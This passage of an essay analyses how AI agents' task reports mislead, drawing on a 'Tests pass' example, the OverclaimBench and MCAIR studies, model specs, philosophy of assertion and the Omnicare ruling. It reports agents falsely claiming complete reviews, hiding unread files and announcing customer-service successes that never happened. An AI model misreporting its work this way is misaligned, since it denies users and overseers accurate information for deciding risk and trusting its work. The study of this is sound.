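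### Is the reader worse off if the claim is true?

The developer in history D loses nothing this time, because the tests do pass and he would also have accepted the change if the agent had run them. The omission may therefore seem harmless.

The developer has lost the chance to decide how much risk to take. Suppose that 3% of untested edits break a test, and 0.1% of edits the agent has tested do. He might reasonably accept a 0.1% risk but prefer to run the tests himself when the risk is 3%. If he accepts 100 reports like the one in history D, he can expect about three broken edits, but he thinks he should expect about 0.1. The other 97 or so edits will break nothing, but he will wrongly credit the agent's testing for what was luck.

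He also wrongly takes each of those 97 successes as evidence that this agent tests its work, so he may rely on it for a larger change where reading the code is much less likely to reveal a fault.

The argument doesn't strictly depend on the risk of harm, because it concludes that the agent misled the developer about the run, and someone can be misled without being harmed. The risk explains why a developer should care.

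### OverclaimBench

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to measure how often agents misreport the extent of their work, using a criterion that requires no judgment about intent. They asked agents to do five large reviews: a security audit, an inspection of cloud infrastructure settings, a release check on a payments service, a review of mathematical proofs, and a planning brief based on a software team's backlog. Each review covered between 100 and 519 files, in which the researchers had planted one to four defects. For example, they switched off the automatic response to an alarm for problems in a fraud-detection system.

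All the reviews were feasible. The agents had working tools and access to all the files, and each collection fit within every proprietary model's context window. The prompts also asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review, so a user wanting only the findings could not be a reason to omit this.

The study covered twelve models, with 20 runs for each model on each review. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three reviews that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. A program used the trace of each run to identify which files the agent or its subagents had opened. It counted a file as opened if even one line found in no other file in the collection had reached the agent.

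Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). A language model read the reports from those runs and sorted them into three groups. In 52.8% the agent falsely claimed a full review, in 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted the review was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Together, these groups make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews and 54.6% of all runs. The sorting was fairly stable. When they repeated it eight times, the model gave the same answer every time for 91.1% of the reports.

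The reports that didn't mention the gap come closest to history D. In one release check, an agent running GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" and traced the service's main functions. Smyth and colleagues note that every number in its statement was true. But an agent can compile a file without reading it, and this one never opened 85 of the modules. One of those 85 contained a planted defect, which the agent's review missed. In the proof review, an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had "cross-checked the 240 lemma files" against the minutes of a seminar, after opening only 21 of them.

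An evaluation that counted only false statements would rank some models quite differently from one that also counted omissions. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, the lowest rate of the twelve models, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 59.0%. But Grok-4.6 failed to mention the gap in another 65.9%, and Claude Opus 5 had no such omissions. Counting both, Grok-4.6 was misleading in 75.6% of its incomplete reviews and Claude Opus 5 in 59.0%, the lowest rate. The highest was 96.2%, for GPT-5.6-luna.

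An agent can say briefly that it did not check everything. One Claude Opus 5 agent read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, reported that number, and called a group of 113 unread proofs "the main gap in what I'm telling you." It found two of the three planted errors.

### What the readers would have missed

The planted defects make it possible to see what a user who trusted the reports would have overlooked:

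| Report and coverage | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. The false claim came after the work, so it did not cause the misses, but it hid the unread files from the person who could have asked the agent to go back to them.

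The agents that admitted an incomplete review missed the most defects. Much of this difference comes from the proof review, where admissions were common and errors were hard to spot. But these agents' users knew the review had gaps, so they had a reason to look further before approving anything.

In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent still read less than half of the lines. One GPT-5.6-sol agent wrote that it had read all 240 proofs when it had seen 57% of their lines, and the benchmark did not count this against it. So the 80.4% figure covers only reports on reviews that missed whole files, and leaves out reports that exaggerate how closely the agent read the files it opened.

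In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required agents to use subagents or forbade it. Requiring subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and they conclude that delegation does not make agents more honest. But a user's overall chance of receiving a misleading report fell from about 46% to 30%, because more reviews were complete.

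The rates would probably be lower for everyday work. Smyth and colleagues designed the collections to be demanding, partly because agents did not reliably misreport their work on simpler ones. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Claude models. Five tasks are too few to represent everything agents do, and some models may have behaved differently because they recognized a test. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

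In OverclaimBench, reading the files was the job the user had asked for, so an agent that hides unread files overstates how much of the job it did. In history D of the date-parser example, the user asked for a fix, and running the tests was the normal way to check it. That agent may have finished the job and overstated only how well it checked.

### Does the agent believe its report?

For the sake of argument, we assume that the agent in history D believes the tests pass. One reason to doubt that agents generally believe what they report is how developers train them.

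After a language model learns to predict text, its developer trains it further by rewarding some of its outputs. If the grader, whether a person or a program, sees only the final report, it can't distinguish a finished job from a convincing description of one. Suppose the grader gives half a point to an honest report of a partial review and 1 point to a report of a full review, or 0 if it notices that files are missing from the review. An agent that has reviewed only some of the files then earns more on average by claiming to have reviewed them all, unless the grader catches at least half of these false claims.

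Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could have produced the reports they observed. In specification gaming, graders reward reports that look complete, so the model learns to make its reports look complete without doing all the work. In goal misgeneralization, the training tasks are so easy that the model always does the work it reports. It could then learn either to finish the work or to report the work as finished, and its behavior in training would be the same either way. The difference would show only later, on a task tedious enough that the model stops early.

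They did not test either explanation. OpenAI provides some support for the first, having attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested came out after that change, and they were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The change was not enough for long reviews, but we can't tell whether it had any effect, because there is no comparison with models trained without it.

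Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *MCAIR*, which tests whether a model's internal activity reveals that its report will be unfaithful. They gave agents some tasks that could not be done as requested, for example because a file was unreadable or a download was unavailable, and similar tasks that could. They marked a report as unfaithful if it claimed or strongly implied success that the trace did not support. A report could still count as faithful if the agent had used a substitute source and said so.

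Three small open models produced 940 unfaithful reports across 3,210 episodes. Xu and colleagues recorded each model's internal state at every step, just before it produced its next piece of text, and trained a simple statistical classifier on the records. When comparing a random unfaithful episode with a random faithful one, the classifier gave the unfaithful one the higher risk score 91% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. Another language model, judging the episodes from the outside, reached about 84% at best.

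In unfaithful episodes, the risk score was elevated before the agent wrote its report. It rose gradually in two of the models and was high from early on in Qwen3-8B. This could suggest that the agents "knew" the work had gone wrong and reported success anyway.

The experiment does not fully support that reading. All the unfaithful reports came from impossible tasks, while many of the faithful ones came from completed tasks. The classifier could therefore score well partly by detecting that a task was going badly, without detecting anything about the coming report. Information can also be present in a model's internal state without affecting what the model does. Such information would not count as a belief, because the agent would not be treating it as settled.

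With a neutral prompt, Qwen3-8B's reports were unfaithful 73.6% of the time. When the prompt asked it to state failures and limitations, the figure fell to 33.1%. If the agent had firmly believed that it had succeeded, a request to mention failures should have made little difference. The instruction may also have led it to look at the evidence more carefully, so in some cases the agent may have had no settled view until something made it form one.

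Xu and colleagues then used the classifier to interrupt agents with high risk scores and ask them to compare their progress with what they had actually done. With the neutral prompt, this reduced unfaithful reports from 73.6% to 16.4% for Qwen3-8B, and from 57.9% to 19.3% for Gemma3-12B-it. These agents evidently had the evidence against their claims of success and could use it when told to. Xu and colleagues decline to call the original reports deceptive, because a trace alone does not reveal intention.

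In other cases, an agent seems to believe that it has checked something when it hasn't. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof to approve, it sometimes restated the faulty step correctly without noting the change, then approved the proof. In these cases, it also reported that it had checked the argument line by line and that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the written proof. An agent reading its own code could make the same mistake, since it knows what it meant the code to do.

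So agents probably differ in whether they believe what they report, and the same agent may differ from one report to the next. The argument about history D holds in both cases. The agent misleads the developer about the run whether it believes that the tests pass or has no settled view, and in the second case it also misleads him about the evidence it has for its claim.

### What developers ask of their models

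Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both companies ask for honesty. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and says Anthropic's puts more emphasis on character and virtue.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* plays a central role in training its Claude models. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic wants Claude to be honest, and to be helpful while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". Whether history D counts as deceptive depends on the definitions above. An agent that left out "not run" from habit has been deceptive if Ellin is right that deception can be inadvertent, but not if an action is deceptive only when it is meant to cause a false belief.

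Some false statements are clearly not dishonest. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz makes an exception for what Anthropic calls "performative assertions", such as playing devil's advocate or speaking as a character. This exception does not cover task reports, because readers take them as sincere accounts of the work.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company has reorganized the document around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

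This comes closer to history D, because it covers what the model does as well as what it knows. But an agent could be truthful about its actions by saying nothing false about them, and "Tests pass" doesn't describe them. Transparency requires more than avoiding false statements. According to Mowshowitz, the new Spec also tells models to support human oversight and make their actions legible, and a report that leaves out how the agent reached its result does the opposite.

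The Spec also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The passage is about serving a person's real intentions, not task reports, but the same pressure to win approval may lead agents to make unfinished work look complete.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. In OverclaimBench, Claude Sonnet 5 was misleading in 82.7% of its incomplete reviews and Claude Fable 5 in 75.5%. Smyth and colleagues tested the GPT-5.6 models before the October revision of OpenAI's rules, so those results are not a test of the current rules.

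Both companies also look for false reports in their own tests. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its published assessments of its Claude 5 models, and acknowledges in one of them that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors it found when GPT-5.6 was used for coding. The report in history D would still pass a test for false claims, because its only claim is true. To catch it, the evaluator would also have to look for missing disclosures, as OverclaimBench does.

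## How the setting changes the evidence a report implies

A developer who reads "Tests pass" about a weekend project may reasonably expect less testing than one who reads it about a payroll system. Some features of the setting change what the report implies, while others change only whether the agent would be wise to run the tests. An agent with good reasons to skip a check can still mislead the developer by not mentioning that it skipped it.

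### When a check is worth its price

Suppose that 3% of untested edits to the date parser break a test, as in the record of 97 successes in 100, and that running all 240 tests takes 4 minutes. Running them saves time on average if an undetected error would waste more than about 133 minutes (4 minutes divided by 0.03).

If the parser belongs to a throwaway script, the developer might lose 10 minutes to an error. The expected loss from not testing is then 0.3 minutes, so the agent should skip the run. In a payroll system, correcting people's wages after an error might take 2,000 minutes. The expected loss is then 60 minutes, and running the tests saves 56 minutes on average. Testing breaks even when an error would take up about 133 minutes.

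This calculation assumes that the tests catch every fault. If they caught only one in five, the break-even point would rise to about 667 minutes. The calculation also treats a minute of the agent's time as equal to a minute of the developer's. If the agent's time were worth a tenth as much, the break-even point would fall to about 13 minutes.

| Setting | Cost of an error (minutes) | Expected loss without a run | Cost of a full run | Does the run pay? |
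|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway script | 10 | 0.3 | 4 | No |
| Payroll | 2,000 | 60 | 4 | Yes |
| Payroll, but the full suite takes nine hours | 2,000 | 60 | 540 | No |
| Payroll, but a server tests every change before release | 10 | 0.3 | 4 | No |

In the third row, the agent could still run the 12 parser tests, which would probably catch most of the likely faults in much less time.

### Why the sum doesn't settle what the reader infers

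The developer doesn't see this calculation, and might disagree with the agent's estimates if he did. What he can infer from the report depends on their common ground, meaning what they both take for granted and know they share. They both know that a test run is the normal evidence for "Tests pass". If the agent privately estimates that an error would waste only 10 minutes and skips the run, the common ground doesn't change, so the report still implies that the agent ran the tests.

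The agent also can't use this calculation to decide what to write after it has decided not to run the tests. Suppose it thinks there is a 99% chance that an error would waste 10 minutes and a 1% chance that it would waste 2,000. The expected loss from not testing is about 0.9 minutes, so a 4-minute run isn't worthwhile. But the developer may know which figure is right. If it is 2,000 and he reads "not run" in the report, he can run the tests himself and save an average of 56 minutes. Since the agent puts the chance of this at 1%, the note has an expected saving of about 34 seconds and takes only a second or two to read.

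### Costs that both sides know

A report implies more checking when an error would be serious, but only if both sides know that it would be. If the developer begins with "This parser runs payroll tonight," he can expect a full test run on the finished code, and he will take "Tests pass" to mean that one was done. If he doesn't mention payroll, the report implies no more than usual. A careful agent might guess from the file names that people's wages are involved and test more thoroughly. That would be wise, but the developer couldn't infer the extra testing from the report.

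The implication weakens much less when an error would do little harm. The agent can run even a throwaway script's tests with one command, so the developer will probably assume that it did. He would stop assuming this if he and the agent both expected agents to skip tests on unimportant jobs.

How hard a check is to run has a more direct effect, because it helps determine which check is normal. Suppose both sides know that the full suite takes nine hours, and the agent reports "Tests pass" after ten minutes. The developer will assume that it ran a smaller set. But if only the agent knows about the obstacle, for example because the test server broke down during the job, the developer will still expect the usual run. The agent then has a good excuse for not running the tests, but it has to tell him that it didn't run them.

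### The request

The developer and the agent both know the wording of the request, so it is normally part of their common ground. An agent that replies "Done" to "Fix it and confirm" states that it carried out a check. If the request was only "Fix it", the same reply at most implies one. A request can also remove the implication. If the developer writes "Fix it, but don't run the tests, because they send real emails," "Done" implies that the agent did not run them.

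The request can also change what kind of act the reply is. Turri points out in *Epistemic Invariantism and Speech Act Contextualism* that "Yes" can be an assertion, a promise, an oath or an apology, depending on the question. He ranks the acts that aim at truth by how much of the speaker's credibility they put at stake. A guess risks the least, then a conjecture, then an assertion, and swearing and guaranteeing risk the most. The more credibility an act puts at stake, the better the speaker's evidence has to be.

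If a developer asks, "What's your guess, do the tests pass?", an agent that has only read the code can properly answer yes. If he asks, "Do the tests pass?", the same answer is an assertion and leads him to think the agent has run them. If he asks, "Can you guarantee that they pass?", even a full run may not be enough, since some test suites fail at random.

### The agent's role

People expect more from a speaker whose job is to know. *Omnicare v. Indiana State District Council and Its Rational Basis Test* (Elzweig and Chambers, 2017) describes how American courts have treated professional opinions. Clients expect a lawyer's opinion about future events to rest on a reasonable amount of research or expertise. By contrast, for much of its history, the Securities and Exchange Commission treated companies selling shares more like ordinary merchants, whose predictions were no better than anyone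 else's.

An agent's role also affects what its report implies, as long as the reader knows the role. If one agent writes code and a second reviews it before release, "Looks good" from the reviewer implies that it examined the change. The same words from the agent that wrote the code may convey little more than satisfaction with its own work.

The company that runs an agent usually gives it standing instructions that users never see. For example, they might describe it as a prototyping assistant that should value speed over testing. The agent may be right to follow these instructions, but a developer who has seen only an advertisement for a "software engineer" will expect an engineer's checks. The private instructions don't change what the agent's report implies to that developer.

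### A team's definition of "done"

Some teams write down what has to happen before anyone calls work done. If the list includes a full test run on the finished code, "Done" implies to a team member that the run took place. The report can come close to stating that, because the team has agreed to use the word that way. An agent that reports "Done" in history D, where it ran nothing, says something false in the team's sense of the word.

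A definition can also weaken the implication. If the team uses "done" to mean "ready for someone to review", the word implies nothing about tests. "Tests pass" would still imply a test run, because the team has redefined only "done".

The definition works only between people and agents who know it. A customer who receives the report will understand "Done" in its everyday sense. An agent that never received the list may also use the everyday sense, while the team assumes the agent has worked through every item. The team could prevent this second misunderstanding by including the list in the request.

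### When someone else tests next

Many projects have a server that runs all the tests on every proposed change and blocks any change that fails. An error in the date parser then wastes perhaps 10 minutes, because the server catches it before it reaches payroll. The agent therefore has less reason to run the tests itself.

If the developer and the agent both know that the server will test the change, "Done" may imply only that the change is ready for testing. But "Tests pass" reports a result that the server hasn't produced yet, so a developer who reads it before the server has finished will assume that the agent ran the tests. The agent could instead write "Ready for the server to test," which is accurate and takes no extra effort.

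A later test protects the developer only if it happens. If the next tester is a person, he may read "Tests pass" and decide that he doesn't need to run it.

### Goldberg's moving standard

These factors change which check a reader expects. Philosophers disagree about whether the setting also changes how much evidence a speaker needs. Goldberg argues in *Defending Philosophy in the Face of Systematic Disagreement* that it does, because the accepted purpose of a conversation helps determine how much evidence is adequate.

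Goldberg explains the accepted purpose through mutual belief, an idea he takes from Kent Bach and Robert Harnisch. A speaker and a hearer mutually believe something if both believe it, each thinks the other is taking it into account, and each thinks the other expects this of him. If they mutually believe that the hearer has a practical task and is relying on the speaker for information, the speaker needs enough evidence to make it reasonable for the hearer to act on the claim. If they mutually believe that the hearer needs certainty, the speaker needs evidence that supports certainty.

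The setting can also lower the standard. Goldberg expects someone who gives him directions to the Empire State Building to know where it is. But he expects a philosopher only to be able to defend a disputed theory, not to know that it is true, because philosophers share the belief that such disputes rarely end in knowledge. Dethier (2022), in *Science, assertion, and the common ground*, gives a related explanation of why scientists can properly assert some conclusions they neither know nor believe.

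On Goldberg's view, the time an error would waste and the time a test run takes affect what counts as adequate evidence, but only when the agent and the developer share those figures. If both know that an error would waste 10 minutes and a test run takes 4, the developer can reasonably act on a 97% chance that the tests pass. If both know that an error would waste 2,000 minutes, he should want a run first, so a 97% chance is not adequate evidence.

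When speaker and hearer share little background, Goldberg thinks the speaker must know that what they say is true. The speaker can't tell how the hearer will use the information, so it has to be good enough even for a demanding use. An agent is in roughly this position when a new user gives it a bug to fix and no background. This suggests that agents should start from a high standard and relax it only when the user gives them a reason.

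### DeRose and the word "know"

Keith DeRose combines the knowledge norm with the view that the meaning of "know" depends on context. In his best-known example, a couple are deciding whether to deposit their paychecks on Friday or wait until Saturday. One of them visited the bank on a Saturday two weeks ago and found it open. If little depends on the deposit, he can say, "I know it'll be open." If they would lose their house because of a late deposit, it seems right for him to say, "I don't know," although his evidence and confidence are the same.

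DeRose argues for contextualism, the view that the truth of "She knows it" depends partly on the speaker's setting. Turri sets out the argument in two premises: a speaker is well enough placed to assert something if and only if he knows it, and how well placed he needs to be varies with context. It seems to follow that the standard for knowing varies too. An agent that has only read the code might then truly say that it knows the tests pass for a throwaway script, but not for payroll code.

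A common objection, which DeRose calls a "warranted assertability maneuver", is that the bank example confuses what is true with what is appropriate to say. When the house is at risk, "I know it'll be open" might still be true but would be misleading. Leite (2005), in *Some Worries for Would-be WAMmers*, rejects contextualism's use of the example but finds this objection hard to defend, because the objector has to explain why "I don't know" sounds both appropriate and true if it is false.

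Leite considers whether Grice's maxims could explain why "I don't know" sounds right. Perhaps the speaker believes he does know, but says he doesn't to convey that he isn't certain enough to wait. Leite compares this to someone who knows his drink is warm but says, "It's not warm. I'd better heat it up," to convey that it isn't hot. A listener who knew what he believed would find this bizarre. Leite suggests a simpler response, which is to deny that "I don't know" sounds right in the first place. It seems odd for the speaker to say it if he is just as confident as before and thinks his evidence is just as good.

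*Assertion, Knowledge, and Invariant Standards* still defends a version of the original objection against all the contextualists' most compelling cases. But Leite's simpler response fits task reports well. An agent that reads the code and then learns it will be used for payroll doesn't need to deny that it knows the tests pass. It can say, "I've only read the code, so run the tests before you use this for payroll." This gives the developer what he needs without settling what "know" means.

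### Constant standards

Another reply to DeRose, *How to Link Assertion and Knowledge Without Going Contextualist*, accepts the knowledge norm and agrees that what people can acceptably assert varies with context, but denies that the standard for knowing must therefore vary too. It distinguishes two ways an assertion can be proper, which DeRose's argument treats as one. An assertion may satisfy the rule for assertion, or it may merely be one that nobody in the conversation should object to. The knowledge norm concerns the first, while the variation DeRose points to is in the second. During the 2004 US presidential race, a man chatting with friends over drinks could say that Kerry would win, and nobody would reply, "But you don't know that." If his six-year-old son really wanted to know who would win, he ought to say that he didn't know but thought it would be Kerry.

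DeRose would say that the standard differs between these two conversations. Alternatively, the rule stays the same and people enforce it less strictly among friends. A father playing chess with his son may let him take back bad moves. The rules of chess haven't changed, but the two have good reasons not to insist on every rule. Similarly, a developer may not mind an unsupported "Tests pass" about a throwaway script, but on this view the agent has still broken the rule.

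Turri keeps the standard constant in a different way. He thinks that assertion always requires knowledge, and that a change of setting may turn an assertion into another act, such as a guarantee, with a stricter requirement. Montgomery, reviewing Goldberg's book *Assertion*, suggests that the knowledge requirement is fixed but other duties can outweigh it. A parent who calls a child's crayon drawing the most magnificent art she has ever seen breaks the rule, but may be right to say it. This defence is less help to an agent in a hurry, because the need for speed could justify skipping the tests but hardly justify leaving "not run" out of the report.

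Benton also holds that the standard is constant, and argues that anyone who thinks it varies must explain why "I don't know" remains an acceptable answer even where the supposed standard is lower than knowledge. They must also explain why the conversational evidence for the knowledge norm, such as the question "How do you know?", seems to turn up in those settings too.

Goldberg's view can partly meet the first demand. If a developer asks, "What's your best guess, do the tests pass?", and the agent replies, "I don't know," the developer can fairly object that he only asked for a guess. Goldberg's view predicts that the reply is less acceptable there. Benton responds that asking what a speaker merely thinks or suspects gives the speaker permission to hedge but doesn't change the standard for a flat assertion. That response doesn't cover settings where a plain statement is acceptable even though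 nobody asked for a guess, as in the conversation about Kerry.

That conversation also counts against Benton's second point, since "But you don't know that" would be out of place there. A defender of the constant standard can again answer that the friends aren't enforcing the rule. The dispute is hard to settle from examples, because people would have much the same conversations under a lower standard as under a constant one that they enforce loosely.

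They also predict much the same inferences from a task report. If the developer and the agent both treat the script as unimportant, the developer should expect less testing, either because the standard of evidence has fallen or because the agent is taking advantage of his tolerance. Even if an agent must always know that the tests pass before reporting "Tests pass", the check needed to know it varies from job to job. The implied check can therefore change with the setting while the standard stays the same.

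### When the two sides assume different standards

Suppose the project is in a folder called "demo", so the agent concludes that errors would do little harm. It reads the code without running the tests and reports "Tests pass." The developer, who plans to copy the project's parser into the payroll system that evening, assumes that the agent ran all the tests.

On Goldberg's view, the agent can't rely on a low standard that only it has assumed. The two sides had no mutual belief that errors would do little harm, so the standard stays at or near knowledge. *Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge* (2017) reaches a similar result with a different argument. A speaker should help the audience believe what, as far as the speaker can tell, the audience's own situation gives them good reason to believe, and that situation may differ from the speaker's. An agent that could see the payroll plans in the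 request should therefore have reported with payroll in mind.

The condition "as far as the speaker can tell" protects an agent that had no way to know. Goldberg makes a similar allowance by sometimes asking what it would be *reasonable* to suppose the two sides mutually believe. If the developer's colleague had put "Prototype only, skip the tests" in the project's instructions, the agent could reasonably think everyone knew about it. The developer might still form a false belief about the tests, but the agent would be much less to blame.

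He would bear the loss in either case because he has to correct the wages. He loses 56 minutes on average when an agent wrongly assumes low stakes, while an agent that wrongly assumes high stakes wastes 3.7 minutes on an unnecessary run. If the agent can't tell which stakes apply, running the tests saves time on average whenever the chance of high stakes is above about 6%. This gives a practical reason for Goldberg's high default that doesn't depend on his theory of assertion.

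Either side can easily correct the mismatch. The agent can write "not run", or the developer can mention payroll in his request. The agent's note is more reliable, because it works even when the developer doesn't realize that the agent has made an assumption. It also helps later readers, such as a manager who receives the forwarded report next month and doesn't know that the folder was called "demo".

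### What a formal opinion implies: *Omnicare*

In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court had to decide what a company's formal statement of opinion implied about its basis. Omnicare provided pharmacy services for nursing homes and received rebates from drug manufacturers. Before selling shares to the public, it filed a registration statement, which tells investors about a company and its risks. Omnicare wrote in it that "we believe" its contracts complied with the law.

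Elzweig and Chambers recount that the document also warned that some states had sued manufacturers over such rebates and that the federal government had expressed concerns. The government later brought lawsuits alleging that the rebates were illegal kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought shares sued Omnicare. The funds relied on a law that covers untrue statements of important facts and omissions that make a statement misleading. Under it, investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

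The Court held that a company's sincere opinion can mislead investors about how the company formed it. This rejected Omnicare's argument that a sincere opinion can't mislead because it tells a reasonable person only what the speaker thinks. The Court did accept that a sincere opinion doesn't create liability just because it turns out to be wrong. SCOTUSblog's *An opinion on opinions* explains that a company can be liable if its statement implies a reasonable factual basis that the company didn't have.

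A reasonable investor who reads an opinion about legal compliance in a registration statement expects it to rest on a meaningful legal inquiry rather than intuition. The opinion could therefore mislead if the company had made no such inquiry. It could also mislead if the company didn't disclose that its lawyers had advised the opposite, or that it knew the federal government disagreed.

The setting matters because investors don't expect off-the-cuff judgments in a registration statement. If an Omnicare manager had said at dinner, "I think our contracts are fine," the other guests would hardly have assumed that lawyers had reviewed the contracts. The rest of the document matters too, because a warning elsewhere in it may correct an impression that the opinion would give by itself. Investors also know that an opinion can involve weighing conflicting facts, so a company doesn't mislead them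 merely by leaving out a fact that weighs against its opinion.

The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Omnicare had misled anyone. It said the investors would have to identify particular omitted facts showing that the company lacked the basis a reasonable investor would expect.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that writes "I believe the tests pass." In a casual chat about a possible fix, this may convey only a guess. On a form that a team uses to approve releases, it implies that the agent has done something to find out. In history D, the statement on the form would be misleading unless the agent added that it had only read the code. An agent that saw a parser test fail and then pass on a second run would resemble a company that had received contrary legal advice, and it should mention the failure. It needn't mention a harmless warning about an outdated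 package.

So adding "I believe" doesn't always remove the implication that the speaker checked. The Court worried that companies could otherwise escape liability for misleading statements by starting every sentence with such words. If an opinion on a release form implies some inquiry, an unhedged "Tests pass" on the same form presumably implies at least as much.

The analogy is limited because the Court's reasonable investor is a legal standard, not a finding about what actual investors infer, and because the law it applied exists to protect people who buy shares. It can also be hard to say in advance what a reasonable investor would expect. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court’s Omnicare Decision Muddies Section 11 Opinion Liability Standards* (2015) calls the new standard "amorphous" and predicts inconsistent results. It advises companies to leave out unnecessary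 opinions and qualify the others carefully.

Companies might therefore tell investors less. The Court thought this unlikely, because companies that want to sell shares have a strong incentive to inform buyers. It also reasoned that a company can protect itself by disclosing the basis for its opinion. An agent can disclose its basis too, by writing "I've read the code but haven't run the tests." If its report doesn't mention the tests, the developer can ask what it ran.

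## What a reader may conclude when reports are often wrong

Suppose the developer knows that agents often skip checks without admitting it. When he reads "Tests pass", he can ask whether the agent is answerable for having run the tests, and separately how likely it is that the agent ran them. The argument for the implied verification was about answerability. It relied on what a cooperative agent would have disclosed and left open how often agents cooperate.

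### Answerable or probable

The same distinction applies to promises. Suppose a friend promises to meet you at eight, but he is late two times out of three. If he isn't there at eight, you can complain because he promised, but you would be unwise to count on him being on time.

*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) summarizes Robert Brandom's theory that someone who asserts a claim takes on a commitment and entitles listeners to use the claim as a premise in their own reasoning. Bakhshi worries that speakers who claim too much may never have to answer for the conclusions others draw from their claims.

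The developer can hold an agent answerable without blaming a machine, by rejecting the work, telling the agent to correct its report, or complaining to the company that runs it.

Something can also be probable without anyone being responsible if it turns out to be false. Suppose an agent has run the tests after 98 of its last 100 edits, and now reports only "I changed the parser." The developer can be fairly confident that it ran them this time too. If it didn't, he can't fault the report, because nothing in it suggested that the tests had been run.

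### 366 complete reviews in 988 reports

OverclaimBench, in which Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models long file reviews, shows how far answerability and probability can diverge. Agents opened every file in 366 of the 1,140 runs. In another 152, they left files unopened and admitted it. A user who received one of the other 988 reports would have seen no admission of a gap, although the agent had left files unopened in 622 of those runs.

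If every agent that opened all the files reported its review as complete, then 366 of the 988 reports that admitted no gap (37%) came from complete reviews. This has to be assumed because Smyth and colleagues classified those runs by what the agents had opened, not by what they reported. The figure would be lower if some of those agents did mention a gap, for example because they had only skimmed some files.

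A user who took the lack of a warning to mean that the agent had opened every file would therefore have been wrong 63% of the time. He could still have held the agent accountable in all of those cases, because he had asked it to review everything and say what it had covered, and it had disclosed no gap.

These reports were weak evidence that a review was complete. Before reading one, the user could put the chance of a complete review at 32%, and a report without an admission raised this to 37%. On the same assumption, complete reviews always led to such a report and incomplete ones did so 80.4% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.24. A single pass from a test suite that misses a fault four times out of five is about equally strong evidence. An admission was far more informative, because only incomplete reviews led to one.

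An agent's explicit claim to have read everything was not much better evidence that it had done so than silence. Agents made that claim falsely in 409 runs and truthfully in at most 366, so it was true at most 47% of the time.

The result also varies by model. The same calculation gives 54% for Claude Fable 5 and 20% for GPT-5.6-terra. It gives zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because that model never opened every file in any of its 40 runs.

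None of these percentages should be carried over to a small bug fix, because Smyth and colleagues made the reviews demanding on purpose.

### False success in customer service

Reports were much more reliable in a study of shorter tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analyzed 9,876 runs from a public benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Another program plays the customer. At the end of each run, the benchmark compares the company's database with the state the request called for, so what the agent wrote doesn't affect whether it is counted as successful.

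The agents, which ran on eight families of models, failed 1,730 times. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's last message. He counted a message as a false success if it had phrases such as "has been cancelled" or "successfully" and no sign of failure. In one example, an agent told a passenger that it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database recorded neither. He counted a message such as "I'm unable to process this" as an honest failure. There were 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 messages that fitted both descriptions or neither. In a sample of 200, a human reader agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time.

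The last column below gives the chance that an announced success was real, if agents announced every real success:

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes, as a share of failures | Announced successes that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 89% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 88% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | over 99% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 93% |

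In the telecom tasks, unlike in the others, the simulated customer could check the result independently. That may have discouraged false claims or exposed them before the conversation ended. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only such domain, had only 15 false successes, and differed from the other two domains in other ways.

The share of failures reported as successes also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Advani found that when it falsely reported success, it had reasoned that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

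### Which rate applies

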